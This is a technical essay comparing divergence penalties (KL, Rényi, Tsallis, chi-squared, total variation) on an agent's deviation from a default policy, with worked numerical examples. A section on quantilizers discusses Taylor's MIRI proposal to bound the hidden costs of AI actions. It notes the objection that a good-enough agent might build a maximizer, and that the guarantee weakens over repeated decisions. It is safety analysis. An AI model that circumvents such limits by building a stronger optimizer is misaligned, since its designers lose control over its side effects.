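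Experiments on urns don't measure the penalty for deviating from a habit, so the sure-thing principle needs a new defence here. For a choosing agent, the principle means that if two sets of changes alter only the utilities of actions 2 and 3, the agent's ranking of the sets does not depend on the utility of action 1. An agent with a hard limit, KL(π‖π0) ≤ R, violates this for any positive R, because the limit is a variational penalty but not a multiple of KL. In a single problem, the limit and a suitably chosen multiple of KL give the same policy, so we can use the principle to distinguish them only by comparing problems.

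Strzalecki also notes a limit on what can be inferred from preferences. Because the logarithm is increasing, ranking problems by (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] is the same as ranking them by E[exp(βX)]. An agent that likes risk and follows its default without deliberating could therefore rank every problem exactly as the KL agent does. To distinguish caution from ordinary risk aversion, he needs a second source of uncertainty that the person treats less cautiously. This can be a lottery with known probabilities, but he also proves a version in which neither source has known probabilities. For a choosing agent, the counterpart would be lotteries whose probabilities it cannot influence.

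### When mixing has a value of its own

The standard axioms of expected utility assume that mixing an option with itself changes nothing, so a coin toss between a bus and an identical bus is just the bus. Rommeswinkel drops this assumption, which he calls reducibility. He keeps associativity, under which the order of mixing does not matter, and the usual axioms of a complete ranking, continuity and independence. Write μ for the probability of a in a mixture of a and b. The value of the mixture must then be

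μ^r U(a) + (1 − μ)^r U(b) + q·H_r(μ), with r > 0.

When r = 1, H is the Shannon entropy of the mixture, and the formula is expected utility plus q times entropy. For other values of r, H_r(μ) is the Tsallis entropy, (1 − μ^r − (1 − μ)^r)/(r − 1). *Procedural Mixture Spaces* (Rommeswinkel, 2019), which contains an earlier version of the theorem, calls this Rényi entropy, but Rényi entropy takes the logarithm of the sum and this formula does not.

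The exponent r comes from associativity, which requires that mixing twice, with probabilities λ and μ, give an option the same weight as mixing once with probability λμ. The weights therefore multiply, and continuity implies that each is a power of its probability. Independence requires r to be positive.

If q is positive, r = 1 and the agent can choose the probabilities, this is the free-energy objective with a uniform default and β = 1/q. But the axioms do not determine the sign of q. Rommeswinkel uses a negative q, a dislike of randomness, to explain the Allais paradox. Many people prefer 100 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million. The entropies are 0 and 0.380 in the first pair, and 0.325 and 0.347 in the second, so a dislike of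 entropy can reverse the first choice without affecting the second. If an agent with a negative q could choose its own probabilities, it would never randomize.

The power-form family also differs from expected utility with a Tsallis bonus, because r distorts the weights on utility too. Suppose r = 2, q = 1 and the agent mixes two equally good options evenly. The mixture is worth 0.5 if each option is worth 0, but only 1.5 if each is worth 2. Under Shannon entropy with q = 1, mixing adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 whatever the options are worth.

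Rommeswinkel obtains r = 1 from the further axiom that the value of an additional mixing step does not depend on the value of what it mixes. For an agent choosing a policy, r = 1 follows more directly if utilities must be weighted by the agent's action probabilities, as in expected utility. A non-uniform default still has to come from outside the theorem, as a conjugate utility.

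## Rényi penalties: what remains when costs add only for independent choices

Suppose an agent chooses what to have for lunch and which route to take home, and the two choices are independent both under its default policy and after it deliberates. Additivity over independent choices requires the cost of changing both to equal the sum of the costs of changing each. The chain rule implies additivity, but additivity does not constrain decisions whose later stages depend on earlier ones. So someone may accept additivity but reject the chain rule because splitting a decision into stages can change the effort it takes.

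Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, describe additivity as an assumption of constant marginal costs, meaning that the hundredth copy of a problem costs as much as the first. This assumption is wrong for an agent that tires or improves with practice, but is otherwise a reasonable starting point.

Like KL, Rényi divergences of every order add across independent choices. Rényi pointed out in *On Measures of Entropy and Information* that this additivity is much weaker than the chain rule. When two choices are independent under both policies, the sum of π^α·π0^(1−α) over all pairs of actions is the product of the two separate sums, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. In the running example, the order-2 divergence is 0.558 for moving from the default to the exponential tilt, and 1.117 for making the same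 move in two independent choices. The chi-squared divergence lacks the logarithm and is not additive. It is 0.748 for one move and 2.054 for two.

### An exponential average of the log ratio

KL is the ordinary average of log(π/π0) under the chosen policy. A more general average first applies an increasing function g to each log ratio, then averages, then undoes g:

g⁻¹( Σ π(a) g(log(π(a)/π0(a))) ).

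Additivity leaves only two kinds of g. Add a second, independent choice in which the agent just rules out some actions. Every action it keeps then has the same log ratio, y, so the log ratio of each pair is the first choice's log ratio plus y. By additivity the average must also rise by exactly y, which means that g(x + y) and g(x) must define the same average. Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem on the value of a decision problem came down to the same condition, which only linear and exponential functions meet. A linear g gives KL. Taking g(x) = exp((α−1)x), with the sign reversed when α is below 1, gives

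(1/(α−1)) log Σ π(a) exp((α−1) log(π(a)/π0(a))) = (1/(α−1)) log Σ π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α),

which is the Rényi divergence of order α. For the tilt, the ratios π/π0 are 0.358, 0.973 and 2.645. Order 2 averages these ratios under the tilt, which gives 1.748, and takes the logarithm, 0.558. KL averages their logarithms and gets 0.323.

Rényi proved the theorem with distributions whose probabilities may sum to less than one, which let him shift the log ratios up or down by any amount. His postulates also allow zero and negative orders, but he thought only positive orders were reasonable.

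If we require an ordinary average, we get KL back. It is hard to say why an agent's costs should follow an ordinary average rather than an exponential one. Gour and Tomamichel (2020), in *Entropy and relative entropy from information-theoretic principles*, find the exponential average hard to justify and see no evident reason for the ordinary one either.

Rényi costs can also have a chain rule if we average the later costs differently than for KL. Jizba and Korbel (2017), in *On the uniqueness theorem for pseudo-additive entropies*, show this for Rényi entropy, averaging the second-stage terms exponentially with weights based on a power of the first-stage probabilities. The same approach works for the divergence. At order 2, choosing between action 1 and the group of actions 2 and 3 costs 0.345, and the choice within the group costs 0.222. Multiplying the second cost by the group's probability,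 0.821, gives a total of 0.528, below the correct 0.558. With an exponential average and a weight of 0.955 on the group (from w²/w0, normalized), the second stage adds 0.213, which gives the correct total. Requiring costs to add over stages therefore singles out KL only if we also require a particular way of averaging the later costs.

### Additivity with data processing

Mu and colleagues drop the assumption about averages altogether. They consider any measure D that assigns a non-negative number, or infinity, to each pair of distributions and meets four conditions:

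- D is zero when the two distributions are identical.
- D is additive over independent choices.
- D obeys the data-processing inequality.
- D is finite when the ratio of the two distributions is bounded above and bounded away from zero.

With finitely many actions, the ratio is bounded in this way whenever both policies give every action positive probability. For all such pairs, they prove that

D(π‖π0) = ∫ R_t(π‖π0) dm₀(t) + ∫ R_t(π0‖π) dm₁(t),

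where R_t is the Rényi divergence of order t, both integrals run from order 1/2 to infinity, and m₀ and m₁ are finite, non-negative weights. Orders below 1/2 need no terms of their own, because each is a multiple of an order above 1/2 with the two policies exchanged.

KL(π‖π0) is the case with all the weight in m₀ at order 1. An equal mixture of KL(π‖π0) and the Rényi divergence of infinite order also satisfies additivity and data processing, and it gives the tilt a penalty of 0.648. KL(π0‖π), which has all the weight in m₁ at order 1, satisfies both conditions too. The two conditions therefore do not even determine which policy should come first in the formula.

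The proof treats a pair of policies as an experiment in which someone watches the agent act and tries to tell whether it is following π or π0. One experiment is more informative than another if the watcher could simulate the second by adding noise to the first. By the data-processing inequality, D cannot be smaller for the more informative experiment. Most pairs of experiments cannot be compared this way, but Mu and colleagues show that if one has higher Rényi divergences than the other at every order and in both directions, then many repetitions of the first are more informative than the same number of repetitions of the second. The result excludes cases in which the two experiments have the same largest or smallest log ratio. Since D is additive, its value for n repetitions is n times its value for one, so D ranks the original experiments in the same order as the repeated ones. D therefore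 depends only on the Rényi divergences, and additivity makes this dependence linear.

### How far the cost can vary

Gour and Tomamichel use nearly the same conditions and fix the unit by requiring that always taking one of two equally likely actions costs log 2. They show that always taking action x must then cost −log π0(x), as it did under the event axioms. For any other policy, the cost must lie between the Rényi divergences of order 0 and of infinite order:

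−log π0(actions that π uses) ≤ D(π‖π0) ≤ log max π(a)/π0(a).

Each bound comes from applying one map to both policies. For the lower bound, the map merges the actions that π uses into one class and those it never takes into another. After merging, the agent always takes the first class, so we know the cost, and by the data-processing inequality the original cost is at least as high.

The upper bound comes from adding noise to a choice between two options. In the running example, let the default probability of the first option be 0.378 (1 divided by the largest ratio, 2.645), and let the agent always take it. The cost is −log 0.378 ≈ 0.973. If we replace the first option with a random draw from the tilt and the second with a draw from (0.695, 0.305, 0), the agent's policy becomes the tilt, and the default becomes 0.378 times the tilt plus 0.622 times the other distribution, which is (0.5,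 0.3, 0.2). Applying the same noisy map to both policies cannot raise the cost, so the cost of the tilt is at most 0.973.

The lower bound on the tilt's cost is zero because the tilt still gives all three actions positive probability. So these axioms fix the cost of always taking action 3 at 1.609 but allow any cost from 0 to 0.973 for the tilt.

A penalty of order 0 would be strange because an agent could take action 3 with probability 0.999999 and incur no penalty, as long as it gave each of the other two actions some probability. Its payoff could get arbitrarily close to 2 without reaching it. Gour and Tomamichel show that if a penalty satisfying their axioms is zero for some pair of different policies, it is zero for every pair that uses the same actions. Requiring a positive penalty for every change of policy therefore excludes order 0 but leaves all the positive orders.

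To recover KL, we need a condition on dependent choices. Gour and Tomamichel identify the weighted-sum rule as what singles out Shannon entropy among additive measures of uncertainty, and the corresponding condition for costs is the chain rule. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* gives a superadditivity condition that also works, which requires that linking two choices never saves effort.

### The policy that a Rényi penalty produces

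Write S for Σ π(a)^α π0(a)^(1−α), so that the Rényi penalty is log S/(β(α−1)). Setting the derivative of expected utility minus this penalty equal to a constant λ gives

U(a) − (α/(β(α−1)))·(π(a)/π0(a))^(α−1)/S = λ.

Multiply by π(a) and add up over the actions. The second term becomes α/(β(α−1)), because the sum of π·(π/π0)^(α−1) is S. Hence λ = Ū − α/(β(α−1)), where Ū is the expected utility under the chosen policy. Substituting this back gives

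π(a) = π0(a)·{S·[1 + β((α−1)/α)(U(a) − Ū)]}^(1/(α−1)).

When α is above 1, an action gets probability zero if the expression in square brackets is negative. As α tends to 1, the power becomes an exponential and the policy becomes the tilt. Bağcı's *Some remarks on Rényi relative entropy in a thermostatistical framework* gives the corresponding formula for a physical system, with energies in place of negative utilities.

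The formula defines the policy only implicitly, because S and Ū on the right-hand side depend on the policy. At order 2 it reduces to a quadratic equation. With β = 1, the running example has S ≈ 1.231. The table compares four orders at the same β, with each entry rounded separately.

| Order | Optimal policy | Expected utility | Penalty | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | (0.104, 0.163, 0.732) | 1.628 | 0.366 | 1.261 |
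| 1 (KL) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 2 | (0.285, 0.355, 0.360) | 1.076 | 0.208 | 0.868 |
| Infinite | (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.400 | 0.693 | 0.707 |

The net value falls as the order rises, because raising the order never reduces any policy's penalty. Expected utility does not follow this pattern. The agent with infinite order never chooses action 1.

The policy has the same power form as the one under a Tsallis penalty of the same order, but with an inverse temperature of βS instead of β. So the order-2 agent in the table behaves exactly like a chi-squared agent with an inverse temperature of 1.231.

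This also explains why a Rényi agent can't make unrelated choices separately, even though its costs are additive. In the earlier example of two binary choices at order 2, S is 1.072 for one choice alone and 1.172 for both together. Adding the second choice therefore raises the effective inverse temperature for the first, which makes the agent more likely to pick the better option there. Under KL, α is 1, so S is always 1 and the second choice doesn't affect the first.

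### A limit and a penalty

Now suppose the agent has a hard limit on how far it may deviate. At a fixed order α, limiting the Rényi divergence to R is equivalent to limiting the Tsallis relative entropy to (exp((α−1)R) − 1)/(α−1). Both limits allow the same policies, so the agent picks the same one. In the running example, limiting either the Rényi divergence of order 2 to 0.208 or the chi-squared divergence to 0.231 leads to (0.285, 0.355, 0.360).

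Bağcı argues that minimizing Rényi divergence has no axiomatic basis because the divergence doesn't have the form Σ π·h(π/π0), which he takes from Shore and Johnson. But in Shore and Johnson's problem, where the targets are fixed, minimizing it gives the same answers as minimizing the Tsallis relative entropy, which does have that form.

The Rényi divergence and the Tsallis relative entropy behave differently as penalties, because a small increase in the Tsallis relative entropy raises the Rényi divergence by that increase divided by S. Above order 1, S grows as the agent moves away from its default policy, so further deviation adds less to the Rényi penalty relative to what it adds to the Tsallis penalty.

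The discount can make the agent jump from one policy to another as β rises. Suppose one action is worth 1 and has default probability 0.1, and the other is worth 0. Under a Rényi penalty of order 2, the optimal probability of the better action rises smoothly to 0.26 at β ≈ 2.77, then jumps to 1 and stays there. At the jump, both policies have a net value of about 0.170, while the policy halfway between them has only 0.119. Under a chi-squared penalty, the optimal probability rises continuously from 0.1 to 1 as β goes from 0 to 20.

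van Erven and Harremoës give the mathematical reason. Rényi divergence is convex in π up to order 1, but not above it. Up to order 1, the objective is therefore concave, and any policy that no small change can improve is optimal overall. Above order 1, solving the first-order condition is not enough, because the solution may be only a local maximum or even a minimum, and two distant policies can tie. A hard limit avoids this problem, since the set of policies within a given Rényi divergence of the default is convex at every order. This seems to me a good reason to use these orders as limits rather than penalties.

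Rényi penalties also lack KL's simple formula for how far a policy falls short of the optimum. Under KL, this shortfall is the policy's divergence from the tilt, divided by β, and physicists read it as a difference in free energy. Bağcı looked for a Rényi version of the formula and found that it holds only as the order tends to 1. In the running example at order 2, the default falls short of the optimal policy by 0.168, but its Rényi divergence from that policy is 0.217.

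### Infinite order and the quantilizer

The infinite-order divergence is the log of the largest ratio π(a)/π0(a). Limiting it to log(1/q), for some q between 0 and 1, means that no action may become more than 1/q times as likely as it was by default. The best policy under this cap gives the highest-utility action probability π0(a)/q, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. This amounts to ranking the actions by utility and sampling, in proportion to the default, from the top q share of the default's probability.

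With q = 0.5, the cap doubles the probability of action 3 to 0.4 and that of action 2 to 0.6, which leaves nothing for action 1. The resulting policy, (0, 0.6, 0.4), is the default conditioned on not taking action 1, so its divergence from the default is log 2 at every Rényi order. With q = 0.3, action 3 gets 0.667 and action 2 gets the remaining 0.333. Action 2 is now below its cap, so the divergence depends on the order. It is 1.204 at infinite order and 0.838 for KL.

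Jessica Taylor proposed this rule for AI systems while she was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that follows it is called a quantilizer, and the default might be the actions a human would probably take (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015). The aim is to improve on human choices without giving much probability to strange actions that score well only because the utility function leaves something out.

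Taylor's argument concerns a cost c(a) that the utility function omits. The designer need not know what it is, only that it is never negative. Since π(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action,

Σ π(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a)c(a).

A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the default's, so the limit is 10 times for an agent that samples from the top tenth. MIRI adds that quantilization is optimal among the strategies with this guarantee. To see why, let the cost c be 1 for a single action and 0 for the rest. The guarantee then limits this action's probability to 1/q times its default probability, so a policy has the guarantee for every such cost only if it obeys this limit for every action. The quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all policies that do.

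For example, suppose action 3 does hidden damage of 10 and the other actions do none. The expected damage is 2 under the default and 4 under the quantilizer with q = 0.5. Under the exponential tilt at β = 1 it is 5.29, which exceeds the quantilizer's guarantee of twice the default. The guarantee fails if c can be negative. With c equal to −4, 0 and 10 for the three actions, its expected value is 0 under the default but still 4 under the quantilizer.

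An agent with a penalty of infinite order also ends up with a quantilizer, but only for some values of q. As the cap rises, expected utility rises in straight segments while the logarithmic penalty rises ever more slowly, so stopping partway along a segment is never best. The agent therefore either includes an action up to its full share or leaves it out. In the running example, it stays at its default for β below 0.990, uses q = 0.5 for β between 0.990 and 1.527, and always takes action 3 above that. No β produces the q = 0.3 policy. At β = 1 its net value is 0.707, compared with 0.700 for the default, so an agent that bears the full cost of the deliberation event, as the event axioms taken literally require, gains little by deliberating here.

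The guarantee depends on the default. MIRI considers the objection that an agent content with good-enough results might build a maximizer to get them. If the default does this with probability one in a million, an agent that samples from the top tenth does so with probability at most one in 100,000. This limit does not help if the default often takes harmful actions. According to MIRI, Taylor also found that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

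Repetition can weaken the guarantee because the divergences add. Over ten independent decisions with q = 0.5, the infinite-order divergences total 10 log 2, so a sequence of actions can become 2^10 = 1,024 times as likely as it was by default. If harm occurs only when the agent takes action 3 ten times in a row, the probability of harm rises from about one in 10 million to about one in 10,000. To keep the factor at 2 for the whole series, the designer would have to cap the divergence over entire sequences of actions instead of for each decision.

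## Tsallis and other f-divergence penalties and the policies they produce

An f-divergence penalty is a sum of one term per action, so a single formula gives the optimal policy for nearly every such penalty. The shape of the convex function f determines which actions gain or lose probability.

### From the penalty to the policy

Suppose that f is differentiable and strictly convex for positive ratios, and that π0 gives every action a positive probability. The agent maximizes

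Σ π(a)U(a) − (1/β) Σ π0(a) f(π(a)/π0(a)).

When we differentiate the penalty with respect to π(a), the factor π0(a) cancels and leaves f′(π(a)/π0(a))/β. Let λ be the multiplier for the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Every action that the agent sometimes takes must then satisfy

U(a) − (1/β) f′(π(a)/π0(a)) = λ.

For an action that the agent never takes, the left side only has to be at most λ, because the action's probability can't fall any further. Solving for π(a) gives

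π(a) = π0(a)·(f′)⁻¹(β(U(a) − λ)),

with π(a) = 0 if β(U(a) − λ) is at or below the limit of f′ as the ratio falls to zero. The objective is concave, so a policy that meets these conditions is the best overall. Raising λ lowers the probabilities, and only one value makes them sum to one. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, prove this for the fine-tuning of language models. They add that if f′ levels off at some finite value u for large ratios, λ must be greater than the highest utility minus u/β.

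One has to subtract λ before applying the inverse function. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves λ out when summarizing earlier results and uses a proportionality sign instead. Taken literally, its formula applies the inverse function to βU and then rescales the result. This is correct only for KL, where subtracting λ inside an exponential is the same as dividing by a constant outside it. In the running example, with f(t) = (t − 1)² and β = 1, the formula gives (0.370, 0.333, 0.296), while the optimal chi-squared policy is (0.325, 0.345, 0.330).

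Adding a multiple of t − 1 to f does not change the divergence, so we can choose f with f′(1) = 0. Then λ is the utility at which an action would keep its default probability. In the running example at β = 1, λ under chi-squared is the default policy's expected utility, 0.700. Under KL, it is the certainty equivalent, 1.027. Under KL with its arguments exchanged, KL(π0‖π), it is the expected utility of the resulting policy, 1.353.

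### The policies compared

The table writes each f so that f′(1) = 0. "Exchanged KL" means KL(π0‖π).

| Penalty | f(t) | Ratio π/π0 | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t − t + 1 | exp(β(U−λ)) | (0.179, 0.292, 0.529) | (0.001, 0.027, 0.972) |
| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | 1 + β(U−λ)/2, or 0 if negative | (0.325, 0.345, 0.330) | (0, 0.360, 0.640) |
| Exchanged KL | −log t + t − 1 | 1/(1 − β(U−λ)) | (0.212, 0.222, 0.566) | (0.061, 0.071, 0.868) |
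| Tsallis, order α | (t^α − αt + α − 1)/(α − 1) | [1 + β(α−1)(U−λ)/α]^(1/(α−1)) | order 1/2: (0.080, 0.133, 0.788); order 3: (0.385, 0.337, 0.278) | order 1/2: (0.007, 0.015, 0.978); order 3: (0.047, 0.491, 0.462) |
| Total variation | \|t − 1\|/2 | no single formula | (0, 0.3, 0.7), among others | (0, 0, 1) |

For Tsallis orders above 1, as for chi-squared, an action gets probability zero if the expression in brackets is negative.

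The behaviour of f′ near zero determines whether the agent stops taking bad actions entirely. Under KL and exchanged KL, f′ tends to minus infinity, so the agent keeps taking every action with some probability. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) limits its closed-form solution to penalties of this kind. Under chi-squared, f′ is only −2 at zero, so removing the last of an action's probability raises the penalty at a limited rate, and the agent can drop the action. In the example, it drops action 1 at β ≈ 2.86 and takes only action 3 from β = 10.

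Without truncation, the chi-squared formula at β = 4 would give (−0.2, 0.48, 0.72). *GeMPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with diffusion models, deliberately allows such negative weights while solving for the policy. Truncation also affects tuning. Latham and Moharrami study a designer who adjusts the weight on one group's utility to guarantee that group a minimum while maximizing another group's utility. When the policy drops actions, a range of these utility weights can produce the same policy, so Latham and Moharrami do not extend all their guarantees for KL to other penalties.

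### Rare good actions and common bad ones

The behaviour of f′ at large ratios determines how readily the agent adopts an action it rarely takes by default. Suppose there are two actions, worth 1 and 0. Subtracting the optimality condition for one action from that for the other gives the β at which the better action rises from default probability p0 to p:

β = f′(p/p0) − f′((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

The next table uses this formula for two tasks, making a rare good action common and making a common bad action rare.

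| Penalty | β to raise the good action from 0.001 to 0.5 | β to cut the bad action from 0.5 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 6.91 | 6.91 |
| Chi-squared | 999 | 3.99 |
| Exchanged KL | 2.00 | 499.5 |
| Tsallis, order 1/2 | 1.37 | 21.7 |
| Total variation | 1 | 1 |

KL gives the same figure for both tasks because each changes the odds by a factor of 999. The chi-squared agent abandons a bad habit easily but hardly ever adopts a good action that it rarely takes by default. Under exchanged KL, the agent readily adopts the rare action, but the probability of the bad one falls only in proportion to 1/β, whereas under KL it falls exponentially.

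A penalty can combine one behaviour for large ratios with another for small ones. Jeffreys divergence is the sum of KL in both directions, so each of its figures is the sum of the two corresponding KL figures, giving about 8.9 and 506. The agent is somewhat slower to adopt the rare action than under KL, and slightly slower to abandon the bad one than under exchanged KL.

Comparing penalties at the same β can mislead, because doubling f has the same effect as halving β. It is fairer to adjust β until each agent has the same expected utility. In the running example, the KL agent has expected utility 1.350 and policy (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). To match that utility, the chi-squared agent needs β ≈ 2.13, which gives (0.127, 0.396, 0.477), and the exchanged-KL agent needs β ≈ 0.99, which gives (0.214, 0.223, 0.564). Compared with the KL agent, the chi-squared agent puts less probability on the worst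 action and more on the middle one, while the exchanged-KL agent does the reverse.

A KL agent would choose the same policy if its utility were the logarithm of the ratio π/π0, divided by β, plus any constant. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) gives the conversion to this substitute utility for several divergences. At β = 1, the two equal steps in utility from action 1 to action 2 to action 3 become steps of 0.57 and 0.36 under chi-squared, and 0.55 and 1.34 under exchanged KL. An observer who wrongly assumed a KL penalty would conclude that the chi-squared agent cares less about the second improvement than the first. The conversion also depends on λ, which depends on the whole menu, and this is why these agents violate IIA. The paper's chi-squared formula omits the truncation, and the paper restricts it to cases where every action keeps a positive probability.

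### Total variation as a threshold

Total variation has a kink at t = 1, so the general formula does not apply. Moving probability δ from one action to another incurs a penalty of δ/β, however likely either action was. The agent therefore takes all the probability from every action that is worse than the best one by more than 1/β, gives it to the best action, and leaves the probabilities of the remaining actions unchanged.

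At β = 0.75 the threshold is 1.33. Action 1 is worse than action 3 by 2, so the agent drops it, but action 2 is worse by only 1 and keeps its probability. The resulting policy is (0, 0.3, 0.7). Below β = 0.5 the agent stays exactly at its default, and above β = 1 it always takes action 3. At β = 1 it is indifferent about moving action 2's probability, so several policies tie.

This resembles satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for accepting an option that is good enough. The agent follows its habit unless the habitual action is too much worse than the best one. But unlike Simon's agent, this one must know the best option, both to set the threshold and to move probability to it.

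### Exchanging the arguments of KL

Machine-learning papers usually call KL(π‖π0) the "reverse" KL and KL(π0‖π) the "forward" KL. Swapping the arguments of any f-divergence replaces f(t) with t·f(1/t), which turns t log t into −log t. Both directions also belong to one family, the Tsallis relative entropy divided by its order α, which gives KL(π0‖π) as α tends to zero and KL(π‖π0) at α = 1.

The direction of the divergence matters most for actions with default probability zero. If we add such an action to the running example, with utility 3, the agent never takes it under KL or chi-squared, and would not at any utility. Under exchanged KL at β = 1, the agent takes the new action with probability 0.483 and the original three with probabilities 0.167, 0.150 and 0.200. Exchanged KL penalizes the agent for making the default's actions less likely, but adds no separate penalty for taking new ones.

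Such a penalty could suit a pianist who wants to keep an old repertoire playable while learning new pieces, since dropping an old piece would incur an infinite penalty, while adding a new one would be penalized only for the practice time it takes from the old ones. It would be a poor choice for a designer who has set an action's default probability to zero because it must never happen.

Exchanging the policy and the *target* is different. Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, describe methods that start from a desired distribution over whole sequences of states and actions and look for a policy that matches it. In a single choice, the target is the exponential tilt, which the agent can match exactly, so both directions of the divergence give the same policy. They give different policies when part of the outcome is beyond the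 agent's control.

Suppose a safe action always pays 1 and a gamble pays 0 or 2 with equal chances, with a uniform default and β = 1. The KL direction used in the free-energy objective gives the two actions equal probabilities because their expected utilities are equal. The other direction averages exp(βU) over each action's outcomes. This gives the safe action a weight of 2.718 and the gamble a weight of 4.195, so the agent gambles 60.7% of the time. Bhole and colleagues connect repeated use of this second method to risk-seeking control. The risk-seeking comes from matching the policy to a target, and a KL(π0‖π) penalty on policy changes would not produce it.

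### Sparse policies in reinforcement learning

Dropping bad actions entirely is useful when there are many of them. In 2018 Kyungjae Lee, Sungjoon Choi and Songhwai Oh did this in reinforcement learning by replacing the usual Shannon entropy bonus with a Tsallis entropy of order 2. A later review, *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists more stable learning and automatic pruning of bad actions among the reported benefits. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) covers the wider class, studying how quickly learning converges when a general f replaces the entropy behind the softmax rule.

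The review's claim that large orders approach a greedy policy, which always takes the best action, holds for an entropy bonus but not for a divergence penalty. An identity in Furuichi (2008), *An axiomatic characterization of a two-parameter extended relative entropy*, helps explain why. With n actions and a uniform default, the Tsallis entropy of order α is a constant minus n^(1−α) times the Tsallis relative entropy. At order 1 the factor n^(1−α) is 1, so a bonus and a penalty are equivalent at the same β. Above order 1 the factor shrinks as the order or the number of actions rises, so the bonus restrains the agent less.

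With utilities of 0, 1 and 2, a uniform default and β = 1, the probability of the best action changes as follows.

| Order | With an entropy bonus | With a divergence penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.440 |

Advice about the order from work on entropy bonuses could therefore move the agent in the wrong direction if applied to a divergence penalty. The factor also means that adding actions to the menu under an order-2 bonus changes the effective β.

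### What each penalty gives up

All the penalties in the comparison are f-divergences, so they are invariant under splitting actions and obey the data-processing inequality. They differ in how costs combine. In the table, w and w0 are the chosen and default probabilities of a group in a two-stage choice, and D1 and D2 are the costs of two independent changes.

| Penalty | Weight on a later cost | Cost of two independent changes |
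|---|---|---|
| KL | w | D1 + D2 |
| Exchanged KL | w0 | D1 + D2 |
| Chi-squared | w²/w0 | D1 + D2 + D1·D2 |
| Tsallis, order α | w^α·w0^(1−α) | D1 + D2 + (α−1)·D1·D2 |
| Total variation | no fixed weight | at most D1 + D2 |

Exchanged KL keeps additivity and changes only the weighting in the chain rule, but unrelated choices still affect each other under this penalty. For example, with two binary choices, each between options worth 1 and 0, a uniform default and β = 1, the agent takes the better option with probability 0.707 when it faces one choice alone and 0.726 in each choice when it faces both. This happens because additivity only determines the penalty for policies that keep the choices independent, and the agent gets a higher reward, net of the penalty, by correlating them.

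Chi-squared and the other Tsallis penalties violate both additivity and the chain rule. All the differentiable penalties other than KL also violate order consistency.

Total variation loses more of KL's properties than the other penalties do. Under a uniform default, two actions of different value that both fall within the threshold keep equal probabilities, which violates even Pitis's mild requirement that better actions be more likely. But total variation is unusual in satisfying the triangle inequality, so dividing a decision into stages never lowers the total penalty.

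### Uniqueness theorems for the rivals

Giving up the chain rule does not mean having no rule for stages. For the Tsallis relative entropy of order α, Leinster gives

D(π‖π0) = D(w‖w0) + Σ w(g)^α w0(g)^(1−α) D(π_g‖π0_g).

At order 2 the weight is w²/w0, which is why chi-squared failed the ordinary chain rule.

The weight is w(g), the probability of reaching the group, multiplied by (w(g)/w0(g))^(α−1). When α is above 1, this second factor increases the weight on choices within groups that the policy reaches more often than the default does. A diner who nearly always orders fish might find it more tiring to compare vegetarian dishes, so the weights aren't absurd, but the rule doesn't explain why the ratio should be raised to this particular power.

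For any order other than 1, Leinster proves that only multiples of the Tsallis relative entropy satisfy two conditions. The cost must not depend on how the actions are labelled, and it must follow the rule above when the two choices are independent. Take lunch and the route home, and write S for Σ π^α π0^(1−α). If lunch counts as the first stage, the total is D(lunch) + S(lunch)·D(route). If the route comes first, it is D(route) + S(route)·D(lunch). Relabelling makes the totals equal, so

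D(route)·(S(lunch) − 1) = D(lunch)·(S(route) − 1).

The cost of every change is therefore the same multiple of S − 1. The proof doesn't assume continuity, or even the measurability that Leinster's theorem for KL assumes. At order 1, S always equals 1 and the equation becomes 0 = 0, so the proof for KL is longer and requires stronger conditions.

Furuichi had earlier characterized the same family with continuity, relabelling and the full weighted rule. His 2008 paper extends the result to a penalty with two orders, a and b,

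(1/(a−b)) Σ [π^a π0^(1−a) − π^b π0^(1−b)],

which is a weighted average of two Tsallis relative entropies when one order is at most 1 and the other at least 1. The printed rule for stages contains a sum over the actions in one group but doesn't specify which group, so it makes sense only if that sum is the same for all of them. Independent choices meet this condition, and exchanging their order as Leinster does then yields Furuichi's formula, up to a constant factor.

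(The name "Tsallis" is a historical accident. According to Leinster, Havrda and Charvát published these entropies in 1967, and several others rediscovered them before Tsallis did in 1988.)

KL's rivals have uniqueness theorems too, so having one is not in itself a reason to prefer KL. The case for KL has to rest on the weights. If the weights are the probabilities of reaching each group, they must add up to one, and they always do so only at order 1, which gives KL, and at the order-0 end of the family, which gives the exchanged KL. If the cost of a later choice should also count only when the agent reaches that choice under the policy it actually follows, only KL remains.

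### An order that every f-divergence respects

Gottwald and Braun question whether one formula should measure the cost of every decision process. They start from the idea that deciding means reducing uncertainty. With a uniform default, their elementary step moves some probability from one action to another that is at least as likely. Policy A is more decided than policy B if such steps, together with any relabelling of the actions, turn B into A.

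To be more decided than another, a policy must have at least as much probability in its most likely action, in its two most likely actions combined, and so on. This order is only partial. For example, neither (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) nor (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) is more decided than the other, because the first has more probability in its top action (0.5 against 0.4) but less in its top two (0.75 against 0.8).

For other defaults, Gottwald and Braun split the actions into equally likely pieces and apply the same test to the pieces. In the running example, actions 1, 2 and 3 become five, three and two pieces, each with default probability 0.1. They show that one policy is at least as decided as another exactly when its divergence from the default is at least as large under every f-divergence. An equivalent condition is that some noisy map turns the more decided policy into the other one while leaving the default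 unchanged.

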